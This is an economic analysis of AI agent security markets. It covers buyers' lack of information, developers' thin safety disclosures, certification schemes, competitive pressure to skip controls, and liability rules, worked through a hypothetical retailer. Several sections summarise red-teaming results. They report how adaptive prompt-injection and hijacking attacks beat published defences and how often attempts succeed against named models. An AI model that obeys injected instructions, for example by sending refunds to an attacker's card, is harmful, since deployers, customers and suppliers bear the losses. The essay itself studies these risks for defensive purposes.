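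In the lemons model, sellers know the quality of what they sell, but Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers. This is partly true of agent developers, who know whether they built a sandbox and how much testing they paid for, but not how often future attacks will succeed against the model.

Akerlof's model suggests that if buyers and developers are equally ignorant of how secure an agent is, trade continues at a price that reflects average quality. Secure agents would then stay on the market, but developers still couldn't charge for extra security that buyers can't see. Equal ignorance therefore weakens the prediction that secure agents disappear, but has less effect on the prediction that developers spend too little on security.

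Buyers may not learn much from experience. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this on 330 people, who each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group. Participants given no information about the systems hardly improved their estimates of how many were bad, even though they found out after every decision whether it was right.

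A label showing each system's measured accuracy helped people make better decisions, even though a third of the bad systems also had a high score. With three bad systems, people who saw the label got about 1.2 more decisions right out of ten, and with six, about 0.8 more. With nine, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Partial information can therefore help buyers, but it helps least when many systems on the market are bad.

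Larkfield would learn far more slowly than these people did. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it bought the secure agent. After a year without an incident, it should raise that estimate to only 52%, because even the insecure agent has no incident in four years out of five.

### What developers publish

Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of their 30 agents, up to the end of 2025. Of the resulting 240 entries, they found no information for 135. Agents for business workflows, the kind Larkfield uses, had the largest share of gaps.

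| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business workflow | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself and not just of the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Three had outside testing on record, and nine had published scores for task performance. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and got substantive replies for only four agents.

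A missing entry doesn't prove that an agent is insecure, or even that nobody tested it. In theory, silence should still be a bad sign. Erlei and colleagues explain that if sellers could prove their quality at no cost, the best would do so, then the next best, until only the worst stayed silent. In practice, sellers publish favorable results and withhold the rest. A developer loses little by staying silent while most competitors do the same. Publishing an agent's weaknesses may also help attackers.

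Known incidents are a poor guide to an agent's security, since an agent may have none on record only because nobody has looked for problems. Eight of the agents had incidents or reported security concerns, including Claude Code, the only agent with public information on all eight topics.

Compliance certificates are much more common than safety results. All but five of the agents had some compliance standard on record, such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects customers' data. Such an audit can be useful without showing whether an email can trick the agent into paying a refund. HubSpot lists compliance certificates for its Breeze agents and says an outside company tried to break in, but it doesn't give the method or the results.

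Some buyers are agents, which find other agents in public registries and pass work to them. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that the common protocols for this describe how to call a skill but have no field for how often it works or what evidence supports the claim. A careful developer can therefore publish the same listing as a careless one.

### Why a test result is weak evidence

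A buyer could ask for the results of a test in which specialists attack the agent, but those results depend on how hard the specialists try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested an agent running on a Claude model from October 2024. Its report, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, compares standard attacks with new ones written for that model, and a single attempt with 25 attempts.

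| Test | Attacks that succeeded at first | Attacks that succeeded with more effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues: attackers adapt to each defence | Near 0% for most defences | Above 90% for most |
| CAISI: new attacks written for the model | 11% | 81% |
| CAISI: 25 attempts instead of one | 57% | 80% |

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so an ordinary thief might succeed less often. But a developer that advertises an attack success rate near zero may have tested its agent only against older attacks.

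The averages also don't separate the attacks that matter most to a buyer from the rest. CAISI's 57% is an average across five malicious tasks, which range from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Larkfield would want to know about the attacks that could empty its payment account.

Comparisons between models are more informative. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably need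 more, since the contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that comparing models' robustness to attack can help users choose a model. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round, which suggests that the ranking reflects real differences. Capability was only weakly related to robustness, so buyers can't simply pick the most capable model.

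Even a good test soon goes out of date. Mittal notes that a provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing its advertisement. Nine of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index let customers choose between models from different providers, so a test result for one model may not hold for a customer who chooses another. Mittal proposes that test results should expire after a fixed period and whenever the model changes. This would make the results more reliable, but the developer would have to keep paying for new tests.

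Much of the risk also depends on the deployer's settings. HubSpot's Breeze agents require a person's approval by default, but customers can let automatically triggered agents run without approval. The same product could be safe at a shop that caps refunds and dangerous at one that doesn't, and the developer's test can't show whether Larkfield will set a cap.

Some protections are easier to judge because they don't depend on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker on nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This filter alone wouldn't protect Larkfield, because an agent that can spend money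 can do harm without revealing secrets. But Larkfield can ask a developer which limits would hold if the model obeyed an attacker completely, and can test one of them by trying to send a refund to a new card.

### When a certificate would help

Buyers who can't check an agent's security themselves could rely on a certificate. Mittal, drawing on the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, argues that a certificate distinguishes secure agents from insecure ones only if a false claim costs more to maintain than it earns.

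Suppose buyers trust a certificate and pay $100,000 for an agent that has one and $40,000 for an agent that doesn't. A developer of secure agents can afford to pay up to $20,000 per agent for the certificate. A developer of insecure agents can charge $60,000 more per agent with the certificate, so it will go without one only if getting certified costs more than that.

A flat certification fee can't separate secure agents from insecure ones. At $15,000 per agent, developers of both kinds would pay. At $30,000, developers of secure agents would lose money by paying, so only developers of insecure agents would pay. Until buyers realized this, the certificate would appear only on insecure agents.

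A test can help buyers identify secure agents because insecure ones fail it more often. Suppose a certificate brings in $60,000, securing an agent costs an extra $50,000, and developers can retake the test as often as they like. A secure agent passes the first time, while an insecure one fails nine times out of ten and so needs ten attempts on average. At $5,000 an attempt, getting an insecure agent certified costs $50,000 on average, which is still worth it. At $7,000 an attempt, it costs $70,000, which is more than the certificate brings in. The developer would then do better to secure the agent and pass the first time, for a total of $57,000.

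Certification works if every agent sold needs its own certificate. A developer that could sell 1,000 copies with one certificate would gain $60 million from a false one, so it would be willing to pay for ten attempts. The certifier would then have to limit retries or publish failures.

Guarantees, another remedy Akerlof mentions, work in a similar way. A promise to cover Larkfield's $800,000 loss would cost the developer an average of $100,000 a year for the secure agent and $160,000 for the insecure one. But a start-up might not have $800,000 to pay out, and Larkfield would have less reason to cap its refunds if someone else covered the loss.

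### What happened with website privacy seals

Websites have already used certificates that were too easy to get. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied about half a million popular sites, 924 of which displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and checked downloads for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and type.

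TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about themselves, and it earned its income from the sites it certified, which paid up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. It had not required a member site to change anything in response to any of 3,416 complaints since January 2003. A dishonest site could therefore get the seal about as easily as an honest one, and may have had more to gain from it.

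In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither figure shows that certified sites ended up safer than others. A fairer defence is that Edelman measured something other than compliance with TRUSTe's privacy rules, since a site could follow those rules and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. But consumers probably took the seal as a sign of general good behaviour.

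Fully informed users would have ignored a seal like TRUSTe's, and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that it survived because some users learn slowly and its early members were reputable. In TRUSTe's full membership lists, the share of untrustworthy sites rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge former members by their later behaviour.

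BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. It required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though that is too few to rule out luck. Its checks were slow. BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. A certifier of agents would find it even harder to be both strict and fast, because it would have to repeat its checks with every new model.

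Anderson warned in 2001 that developers who pay for their own evaluation will look for the easiest evaluator. The same problem affected government certification schemes, and Anderson and Moore found that some "approved" products were less secure than products picked at random. An insurer has a better reason to test honestly because it has to pay claims. Edelman's method would also work for agents if someone collected incident rates for agents with and without a certificate.

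### Buyers who can test for themselves

Large buyers don't have to rely on certificates. A bank can have its own specialists attack an agent in the settings it will use and repeat the test after each update. It can also add security terms to the contract, such as requiring notice before the developer changes the model.

Large buyers seem to care somewhat about security. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 98% of 150 IT and security decision-makers said they would consider controls on agents when renewing software contracts, but only 17% called them a significant requirement. The rest described them as a positive influence. Okta sells software for controlling access, so these figures may overstate buyers' interest. Managers also have personal reasons to settle for less. Anderson observed that they often buy products they know to be inferior from well-known suppliers, because nobody will blame them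 if something goes wrong.

Serious testing wouldn't pay for Larkfield. If competition pushes prices down to cost, Larkfield gains $20,000 from buying a secure agent and $10,000 from buying an insecure one. Telling them apart is therefore worth at most $10,000, which wouldn't buy many days of a specialist's time. A retailer that needed 200 such agents could justify spending up to $2 million on testing.

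Larkfield could copy the large retailer's choice of agent, but it wouldn't get the retailer's settings or contract terms. Larkfield's customers and suppliers, who bear more than half of the loss from an incident, can't test the agent and may not know it exists.

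## Does competition make firms cut security?

Competition makes firms cut security when being early wins customers and other people bear most of the loss from accidents. It can make firms improve security when customers can see how secure a product is, or when firms pay for their own accidents and those that have fewer can charge less than their rivals.

Agent developers compete to sign up customers first, and in their hurry they may leave a flaw in a product that thousands of firms use. Deployers such as Larkfield are trying to cut costs before their rivals do, and haste is more likely to lead them to give an agent too much access. That mainly endangers the deployer's own business, customers and suppliers.

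### The race to sell agents

In 2001, Anderson explained why software companies often release products before they are secure. A program is worth more to each user when many others use it. The first copy may cost millions to make and the next almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company, so arriving early matters a great deal. Anderson thought it was rational in such markets, and not a moral failing, for a company to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

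Switching costs show roughly how much a developer can gain by signing up customers before its rivals do. Suppose Larkfield would have to spend $50,000 to reconnect its mailbox, sales records and payment account and retrain its staff if it switched to another developer's agents. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the value of a company's customer base should equal the total cost to its customers of switching. The customer base of a developer with 1,000 customers like Larkfield would then be worth $50 million. If three months of extra testing let a rival sign up a fifth of those customers first, the delay would cost the developer $10 million, probably far more than the testing itself.

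Security can also discourage the other companies that a platform needs. Anderson argued that Windows 95 and 98 had weak protections because mandatory security would have made it harder for developers to write Windows programs. Platforms for building agents may leave their guardrails optional for the same reason.

Customers may be less locked in to the model itself. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), a survey of 2,000 technology executives, puts the average useful life of an AI model at about 14 months, and 71% of them said their main reason for replacing models was that better ones had come out. A model provider gains less from being first if its customers switch models that quickly. The agent product that connects the model to a firm's systems is harder to replace.

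Releasing early is also profitable because software is cheap to repair. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang model a company that can release a product with more bugs now and patch it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers need it, whereas a carmaker has to repair every faulty car. A $300,000 patch would cost $3,000 per customer with 100 customers but $30 per customer with 10,000, so a larger market makes releasing early and patching later more attractive.

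Releasing early isn't always bad for society. In the model, a company with no competitors releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. An earlier version of the paper, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), adds a competitor. The company with the more valuable product then releases it earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but also invests more in patches, so its customers get better support after release.

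That conclusion fits a word processor better than an agent with access to a payment account. The agent's flaws can hurt suppliers and shoppers who gained nothing from the early release, and a patch doesn't recover stolen refunds. A complete patch may not even be possible if David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre is right about prompt injection. A developer can still add approval steps or tighter default permissions later, but by then its customers may have built their work around an agent without them.

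### A rollout game

Both races have the same basic structure. Suppose two firms are about to launch agents and will earn a total of $12 million. Each can do the security work first, or skip it and launch early. If both make the same choice, each earns $6 million. If only one skips the work, it earns $10 million and its rival earns $2 million. Any firm that skips the work also bears an expected loss of $L million.

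| Result in $ millions (first firm / second firm) | Second firm secures | Second firm skips |
|---|---|---|
| First firm secures | 6 / 6 | 2 / 10 − L |
| First firm skips | 10 − L / 2 | 6 − L / 6 − L |

Before L is subtracted, skipping raises a firm's profit by $4 million whatever its rival does, from $6 million to $10 million if the rival secures and from $2 million to $6 million if the rival skips. Each firm should therefore skip if L is below 4 and secure first if L is above 4. When L is 3, both skip, neither gets a head start, and each ends up with $3 million instead of the $6 million it would have earned if both had secured.

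The outcome depends on how much of the loss each firm bears. If each firm that skips the security work causes $8 million of expected harm and bears a quarter of it, L is 2, so both firms skip the work and keep $4 million each. Other people lose $12 million, more than the two firms make together. If each firm had to bear more than half of the harm it caused, L would be above 4 and both would do the security work, even though they would compete just as hard for customers.

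Some firms may skip security work only because they fear their rival will. In a variant of the example, a firm that skips alone earns $9 million and the slower firm only $1 million, because some impatient customers go to a third company. With L at 4, each firm now prefers to secure if its rival does ($6 million against $5 million) and to skip if its rival does ($2 million against $1 million). If each expected the other to skip, both would, even though both would rather secure. Credible assurance from the rival would be enough to prevent this, whereas in the first game with L below 4, each firm would skip even if it knew its rival would secure.

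With no controls on its agents, Larkfield would expect to lose $2 million a year. With the best level of controls, it would pay $794,000 a year, counting both the controls and its remaining losses. It should therefore skip controls if the head start from doing so brings in more than about $1.2 million a year in extra profit. If it also had to pay for its customers' and suppliers' losses, the head start would have to bring in more than $6.3 million a year. Between those two figures, competition leads Larkfield to skip controls even though the total cost to Larkfield, its customers and its suppliers exceeds the extra profit.

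Larkfield could also launch early and add controls after three months. This would add only about $300,000 to its expected losses, so even a small head start could justify it. Outsiders' expected losses would rise by about $1.2 million during those months. The plan depends on Larkfield actually adding the controls.

### What managers say about the pressure

Firms that switch off a security control "temporarily" often don't switch it back on, in the experience of Gerald Auger, head of the training company Simply Cyber, who is quoted in Delinea's *Uncovering the Hidden Risks of the AI Race* (2026).

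Delinea, which sells access-control software, paid for a survey of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries whose organisations were using or piloting AI. The company reports that 90% of organisations press their security teams to loosen access controls for AI-driven automation, though only about 20% of respondents called the pressure strong. When security requirements conflicted with speed, fewer than a third enforced them consistently. About a quarter granted exceptions case by case, and another quarter temporarily disabled controls or gave permanent access.

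In Delinea's survey, 73% agreed that giving agents and other software accounts permanent access increases risk, but 74% said they needed it to keep systems running as people expect. Asked about the biggest barrier to reducing this access, 25% named performance or reliability and 18% named the business's expectations of speed. Haste is therefore only one of several reasons for weak controls, and not the most common.

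In the IBM survey, 77% of organisations reported that AI adoption was outpacing their governance, and 80% of technology leaders had orders from their chief executive to transform the business. Rivalry needn't be the cause of the governance gap, since slow committees could also produce it. IBM describes a trap in which some firms give up safety for speed, while others slow down and become less competitive. But it also reports that firms with controls built into their systems run 16 times as many agents as firms that rely on manual checks, and have 18% higher operating margins. IBM, which sells tools and advice for governing AI, cautions that such findings are associations and don't prove cause. A well-run, profitable company may be able to afford both more agents and better controls.

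Managers may also fear for their own jobs. CIO Dive reports that 61% of technology executives feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead their organisation through the AI transition. The figure comes from a survey for Writer, which sells an AI agent platform and so benefits from urgency about adopting AI. It is also unclear whom the 61% describes. Writer (2026) applies the figure to chief executives, but Writer's press release puts the share of chief executives at 64%.

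Even a smaller share would matter. Managers gain more from skipping security than their firms do if they might lose their jobs for being late and expect to have left before any breach. In the rollout game, such a manager might skip security even when L is above 4.

These surveys give better evidence that firms are hurrying than that competition is the reason. In Delinea's report, the link to rivals comes largely from specialists such as Chris Hughes of Resilient Cyber, who says businesses fear falling behind competitors that use agents. His explanation is plausible, and Choi's account of firms holding back from more capable AI omits this pressure. But the surveys don't compare firms that have many rivals with firms that have few.

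### A model in which rivals spend more

Competition can also push deployers to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one AI provider serves several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice to a customer who wants to cancel a booking. Such mistakes cost the agency money through a damaged reputation or a fine. The provider and the agencies can each make these mistakes rarer by training the model on more safety examples.

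An agency's cost per booking, including the cost of mistakes, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how much imperfect training costs. The agency adds k safety examples of its own and the provider supplies n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's examples fit the agency's work less well, and β determines how quickly mistakes fall as examples accumulate. Tsoy points out that this is mathematically the same as one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas for breach risk. If β is 1 and the provider hasn't already supplied more than the agency wants, the agency does best when

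k + n^ρ = √(bA/λ)

where λ is the price of one example and A measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its cost per booking.

Competition affects investment in safety through A. An agency that makes fewer costly mistakes has lower costs, so it sells more bookings, some of them taken from rivals. The agency counts the bookings it takes from rivals as a gain, but they add nothing to the industry's total. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than it would if the agencies acted together to maximise their joint profit.

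Firms can spend above that level and still spend too little. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms that offer fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), with β at 1. It shows the effective amount of safety training behind each firm's model, scaled so that the amount two competing firms would choose equals 100.

| Competing firms | What each firm chooses | Best for the industry's profit | Best for firms and consumers together |
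|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

With five firms, each chooses far more than the 54 that would maximise the industry's profit, but slightly less than the 86 that would be best for firms and consumers together. Each also chooses less than it would with only one rival, because it sells less and so gains less from a saving on every sale. Competition can therefore make firms spend more than they would if they cooperated, although each firm spends less when it has more rivals.

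The last column includes what consumers gain from cheaper and more plentiful services, but not the harm that accidents do to them. Including that harm would make the best level higher, perhaps much higher for an agent that handles other people's money.

The provider has a weaker incentive than its customers because it pays for its safety training before it negotiates fees, and then keeps only part of the value that the training creates. Suppose it charges by subscription and has half of the bargaining power, ρ is 0.5, and the firms also do some training of their own. The provider then does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately. In this case they make up the difference themselves, so their models end up just as safe, though at a higher total cost. Larkfield couldn't make up the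 difference, because it can't retrain its provider's model to resist hidden instructions.

Tsoy's result depends on the assumption that deployers bear the accident costs. If they bore a quarter of those costs, b would fall to a quarter of its value and, with β at 1, firms would choose half as much safety training. The model also assumes that all firms are alike and that no firm uses AI to drive its competitors from the market, and it leaves out catastrophic risks.

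Tsoy's model differs most from the rollout game in what firms give up for safety. In the model, extra safety training costs money but doesn't delay the launch or make the product less useful. That assumption is reasonable for collecting more examples of bad legal advice, but not for least privilege or human approval, which can take away some of the work a firm bought the agent to do.

### Patches and patient records

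Nobody seems to have measured how competition affects the security of agents, but researchers have studied its effect on security in software and in hospitals. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) examined flaws shared by several companies' products. They compared how long companies took to release a patch when more or fewer others shared the flaw, and found that both rivals in the same market and companies in other markets with the same flaw influenced patching.

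An earlier version of the paper, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), reports in its abstract that competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average, because users compare similar products and punish companies that patch slowly. The risk that another company would patch first, and so reveal the flaw to attackers, brought them forward by about 24 days.

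Hospitals seem to have more data breaches where they face more competition. In *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012) counted about 200 breaches at American hospitals between 2006 and 2011. They measured competition in each local area by squaring every hospital's percentage share of the beds and adding up the results. Five equal hospitals score 2,000 and four score 2,500, so a higher score means less competition. A rise of 100 points went with about 5% fewer breaches, so an area with four equal hospitals would have roughly a quarter fewer breaches than an area with five.

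Some of that difference may come from the number of hospitals in each area. Gaynor and colleagues adjusted for an area's beds, population and income, but not for its number of hospitals. If every hospital had the same chance of a breach, an area with four would have 20% fewer breaches than an area with five, even if all of them protected their data equally well. Larger hospitals have more breaches, so this probably explains only part of the result.

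Analyzing hospitals individually avoids the problem, but the evidence is weaker. Hospitals in competitive areas still appeared more likely to have a breach, but the difference was statistically significant only in the simplest calculation, which did not adjust for hospital or market size. The study also compares different places rather than following the same places as competition changes, so some other feature of competitive areas could be responsible.

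Gaynor and colleagues suggest that competing hospitals move money from data protection to things patients can see. They found that hospitals in competitive areas were more likely to train junior doctors and to have links with a medical school. This fits their explanation, although big-city hospitals may have such links for other reasons.

The two studies can both be right. Once a software flaw is public, customers can see which companies have fixed it, but patients have no similar way to compare how hospitals store their records.

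A company's security spending depends on how many rivals it has, as well as on what customers can see. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) studies web browsers, which are free, so companies compete on quality. In its model, a company with no rivals spends nothing on security because its users have no alternative. Each company's security level is highest when there are two companies and 40% lower when there are ten, because each then has a smaller share of users to win. Loyal users weaken the incentive further, and each company's security level falls by about 29% if half of all users would never switch.

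Jo's data on 586 browser flaws from 2007 to 2016 fit this pattern. Companies patched faster when a few of them held most of the market, but a very dominant company patched more slowly. Security may therefore be better in a market with a few strong rivals and customers who are willing to leave than in one with a monopoly or many small firms.

### Which controls does a race threaten?

Competition among agent developers should improve security most after someone publishes an attack, because customers can then try it on rival products and see which ones stop it. Before launch, buyers can rarely tell a secure agent from an insecure one, so a developer that spends three more months on testing loses sales without gaining a reputation for safety. I therefore expect competition to make developers fix well-known attacks quickly but test too little for unknown ones.

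Whether competition makes deployers cut security depends largely on whose money is at risk and how long the control takes to set up. False refunds come out of Larkfield's own profits, so a rival that prevents them can charge less for the same chair. Because a cap on refunds is also quick to set up, competition encourages Larkfield to have one.

Limiting what the agent can read might take Larkfield months, because it would have to rebuild the agent so that a stranger's email couldn't be used to reach other customers' messages. Shoppers would notice only that refunds arrived more slowly than at other shops. If the messages leaked, the people who wrote them would bear most of the loss. A rival that skipped the rebuild would have lower costs and faster service until something went wrong.

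## Who is liable for an agent's damage, and would stricter rules raise security?

When an agent causes a loss, the victim will usually seek compensation first from the firm that deployed it. Recovering money from the agent developer or the model provider is harder, because their contracts limit what they owe and they are seldom legally liable for purely financial losses. Economists and lawyers call the result a liability gap, meaning that the party who could have prevented a loss doesn't have to pay for all of it. Stricter rules would make firms spend more on security where victims can collect compensation, but would change little elsewhere.

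Liability can improve security in general or compensate victims, and DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) points out that these goals often call for different rules. For example, a public fund that repaid Larkfield's customers would help them without giving Larkfield any reason to spend more on security.

### What each rule would do to Larkfield

Under negligence law, a firm pays for harm only if it caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If neither rule applies, the victim bears the loss.

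A breach of Larkfield's agents costs the firm $4 million and outsiders $12 million. The table shows how much Larkfield would spend on controls under each rule, assuming at first that every victim sues and wins whenever the rule allows it.

| Rule | Spending on controls | Chance of a breach | Larkfield's total expected cost | Outsiders' expected loss after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $347,000 | 11% | $794,000 | $1,342,000 |
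| Negligence, with reasonable care set at $347,000 | $347,000 | 11% | $794,000 | $1,342,000 |
| Negligence, with reasonable care set at $794,000 | $794,000 | 5.6% | $1,018,000 | $671,000 |
| Strict liability | $794,000 | 5.6% | $1,689,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability, for a firm with only $6 million to lose | $448,000 | 9% | $995,000 | $913,000 |

Under strict liability, Larkfield must pay for the full $16 million in damage, so the level of security spending that is best for Larkfield is also best for society. A negligence rule can lead to the same spending, but only if the court sets the standard of care high enough. If most shops like Larkfield spend $347,000 and the court treats common practice as reasonable care, the rule won't lead Larkfield to spend more.

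Courts can find a firm negligent even if it followed common practice. In 1932, an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few tugs had them at the time. The judge, Learned Hand, later proposed a test under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent. Larkfield would fail this test if it spent $347,000 on controls, because another $100,000 would prevent about $327,000 of expected losses a year, most of which would fall on other people.

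A real judge won't know these probabilities and will more likely ask whether Larkfield lacked some obvious control, such as a cap on refunds. Only about a third of firms in the EMA survey limited their agents to least privilege, so a court that went by industry custom would set a low standard of care.

### When victims don't sue

If 100,000 people share the $12 million loss equally, each loses $120, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Class actions help in some countries, but many victims will never learn which firm's agent leaked their details.

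If outsiders recover only a quarter of their losses, Larkfield expects a breach to cost it $7 million under strict liability instead of $16 million, and its best level of security spending falls to $492,000. A negligence rule can keep spending higher. If the court sets reasonable care at $794,000, Larkfield can spend that much and owe outsiders nothing, which brings its total expected cost to $1,018,000. Spending less would bring that total to at least $1,083,000, so it complies. It would ignore the standard only if outsiders recovered less than about 19% of their losses.

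This advantage depends on Larkfield owing compensation for every breach that happens while its controls are below standard. If the court made Larkfield pay only for breaches that better controls would have prevented, the company would spend $492,000 under either rule.

Liability also has less effect on a firm that can't pay. A firm like Larkfield with only $6 million to lose would go bankrupt after a breach, and outsiders would recover $2 million of their $12 million in losses. The firm would spend $448,000 on security under strict liability. Under the negligence rule, it would narrowly prefer to ignore the standard and spend the same amount. Many agent developers are start-ups, so this problem may be common. Compulsory insurance is one possible solution.

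### How software makers came to pay so little

*Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software* (Scott, 2008) describes how software companies used American sales law to shift the risk of insecure products to their customers. The companies' licences disclaimed warranties and limited what a customer could claim. A few customers sued anyway and lost. In a 1979 case, a federal court refused to recognise a new claim for "computer malpractice". Lawfare's *Bad Code* describes how courts have continued to interpret licence agreements against users.

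A victim who never signed a licence may still be blocked by the economic loss rule, which in many American states prevents people from suing in tort (the law of wrongs outside contracts) for purely financial losses. If a faulty agent overheats a machine and burns down Larkfield's warehouse, Larkfield can sue for the warehouse. If the agent sends $200,000 to a thief, the loss is purely financial, and Larkfield has to rely on its contract with the developer. Courts developed the rule partly because a single mistake can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people, as software failures very often do.

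Proving the cause is difficult too. A software maker can argue that the criminal caused the loss, or that the customer did by failing to install a patch. When the target is an agent, the victim also can't easily reproduce the attack, because the same email may work once and fail the next time.

Courts can sometimes infer fault without a technical explanation. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could do so without examining the car's data. A refund sent to a stranger's card might support a similar inference. Fault would be harder to infer from a contract that an agent negotiated badly.

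### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

A lawsuit by Delta Air Lines against the security company CrowdStrike is testing these protections. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a defective update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). No attacker was involved, but a hijacked agent would raise the same question of whether a supplier has to pay for a customer's business losses.

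Delta, which sued CrowdStrike, says it lost over $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any payment to single-digit millions, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. That would be at most 2% of the claimed loss. Cybersecurity specialist Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management that most security companies' contracts exclude or cap such damages, so a customer can win in court and still spend more on the case than it recovers.

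In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update with hardly any testing and installed it on Delta's machines even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates. Gross negligence is a far more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence, and Georgia courts generally won't enforce a contract term that excuses it. The judge dismissed one of Delta's fraud claims and was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule.

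Delta and CrowdStrike were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter that ended in April 2026. It recorded $18.1 million in outage-related expenses for the quarter, after insurance. Its settlement offers to customers were too small to affect its results, and insurance covered them entirely. CrowdStrike has also blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems. If that is right, making CrowdStrike pay the full $500 million would weaken Delta's reason to modernise them.

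Passengers have had even less success against CrowdStrike. A federal court in Texas dismissed their suit because the law that deregulated airlines blocks state-law claims related to airline services, according to CrowdStrike's statement on the ruling. The court did not rule that software makers owe nothing to people who aren't their customers. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May, and in June the passengers asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). Delta's customers can pursue some claims against Delta (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*), so a company may be liable to its own customers even when another company's software failed.

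### Would liability make developers more careful?

Ending these protections might not improve security much. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies in a model of a software company and its users. The policies require the company to compensate users for losses from attacks, pay their costs of installing patches, or meet a government security standard. The results depend mainly on how often "zero-day" attacks occur, in which criminals exploit a flaw before the company has released a patch.

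| Policy | Zero-day attacks unlikely | Zero-day attacks likely |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays users' losses | Can improve security and total welfare | Doesn't help |
| Company pays users' patching costs | Paying in full can be best | Paying a share helps if patching is cheap |
| Government sets a standard | Can beat both kinds of liability | Less suitable than sharing patching costs, if those aren't too high |

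The table covers the long run, when the company can invest in making its product more secure. In the short run, when security is fixed, making the company pay for losses doesn't improve welfare.

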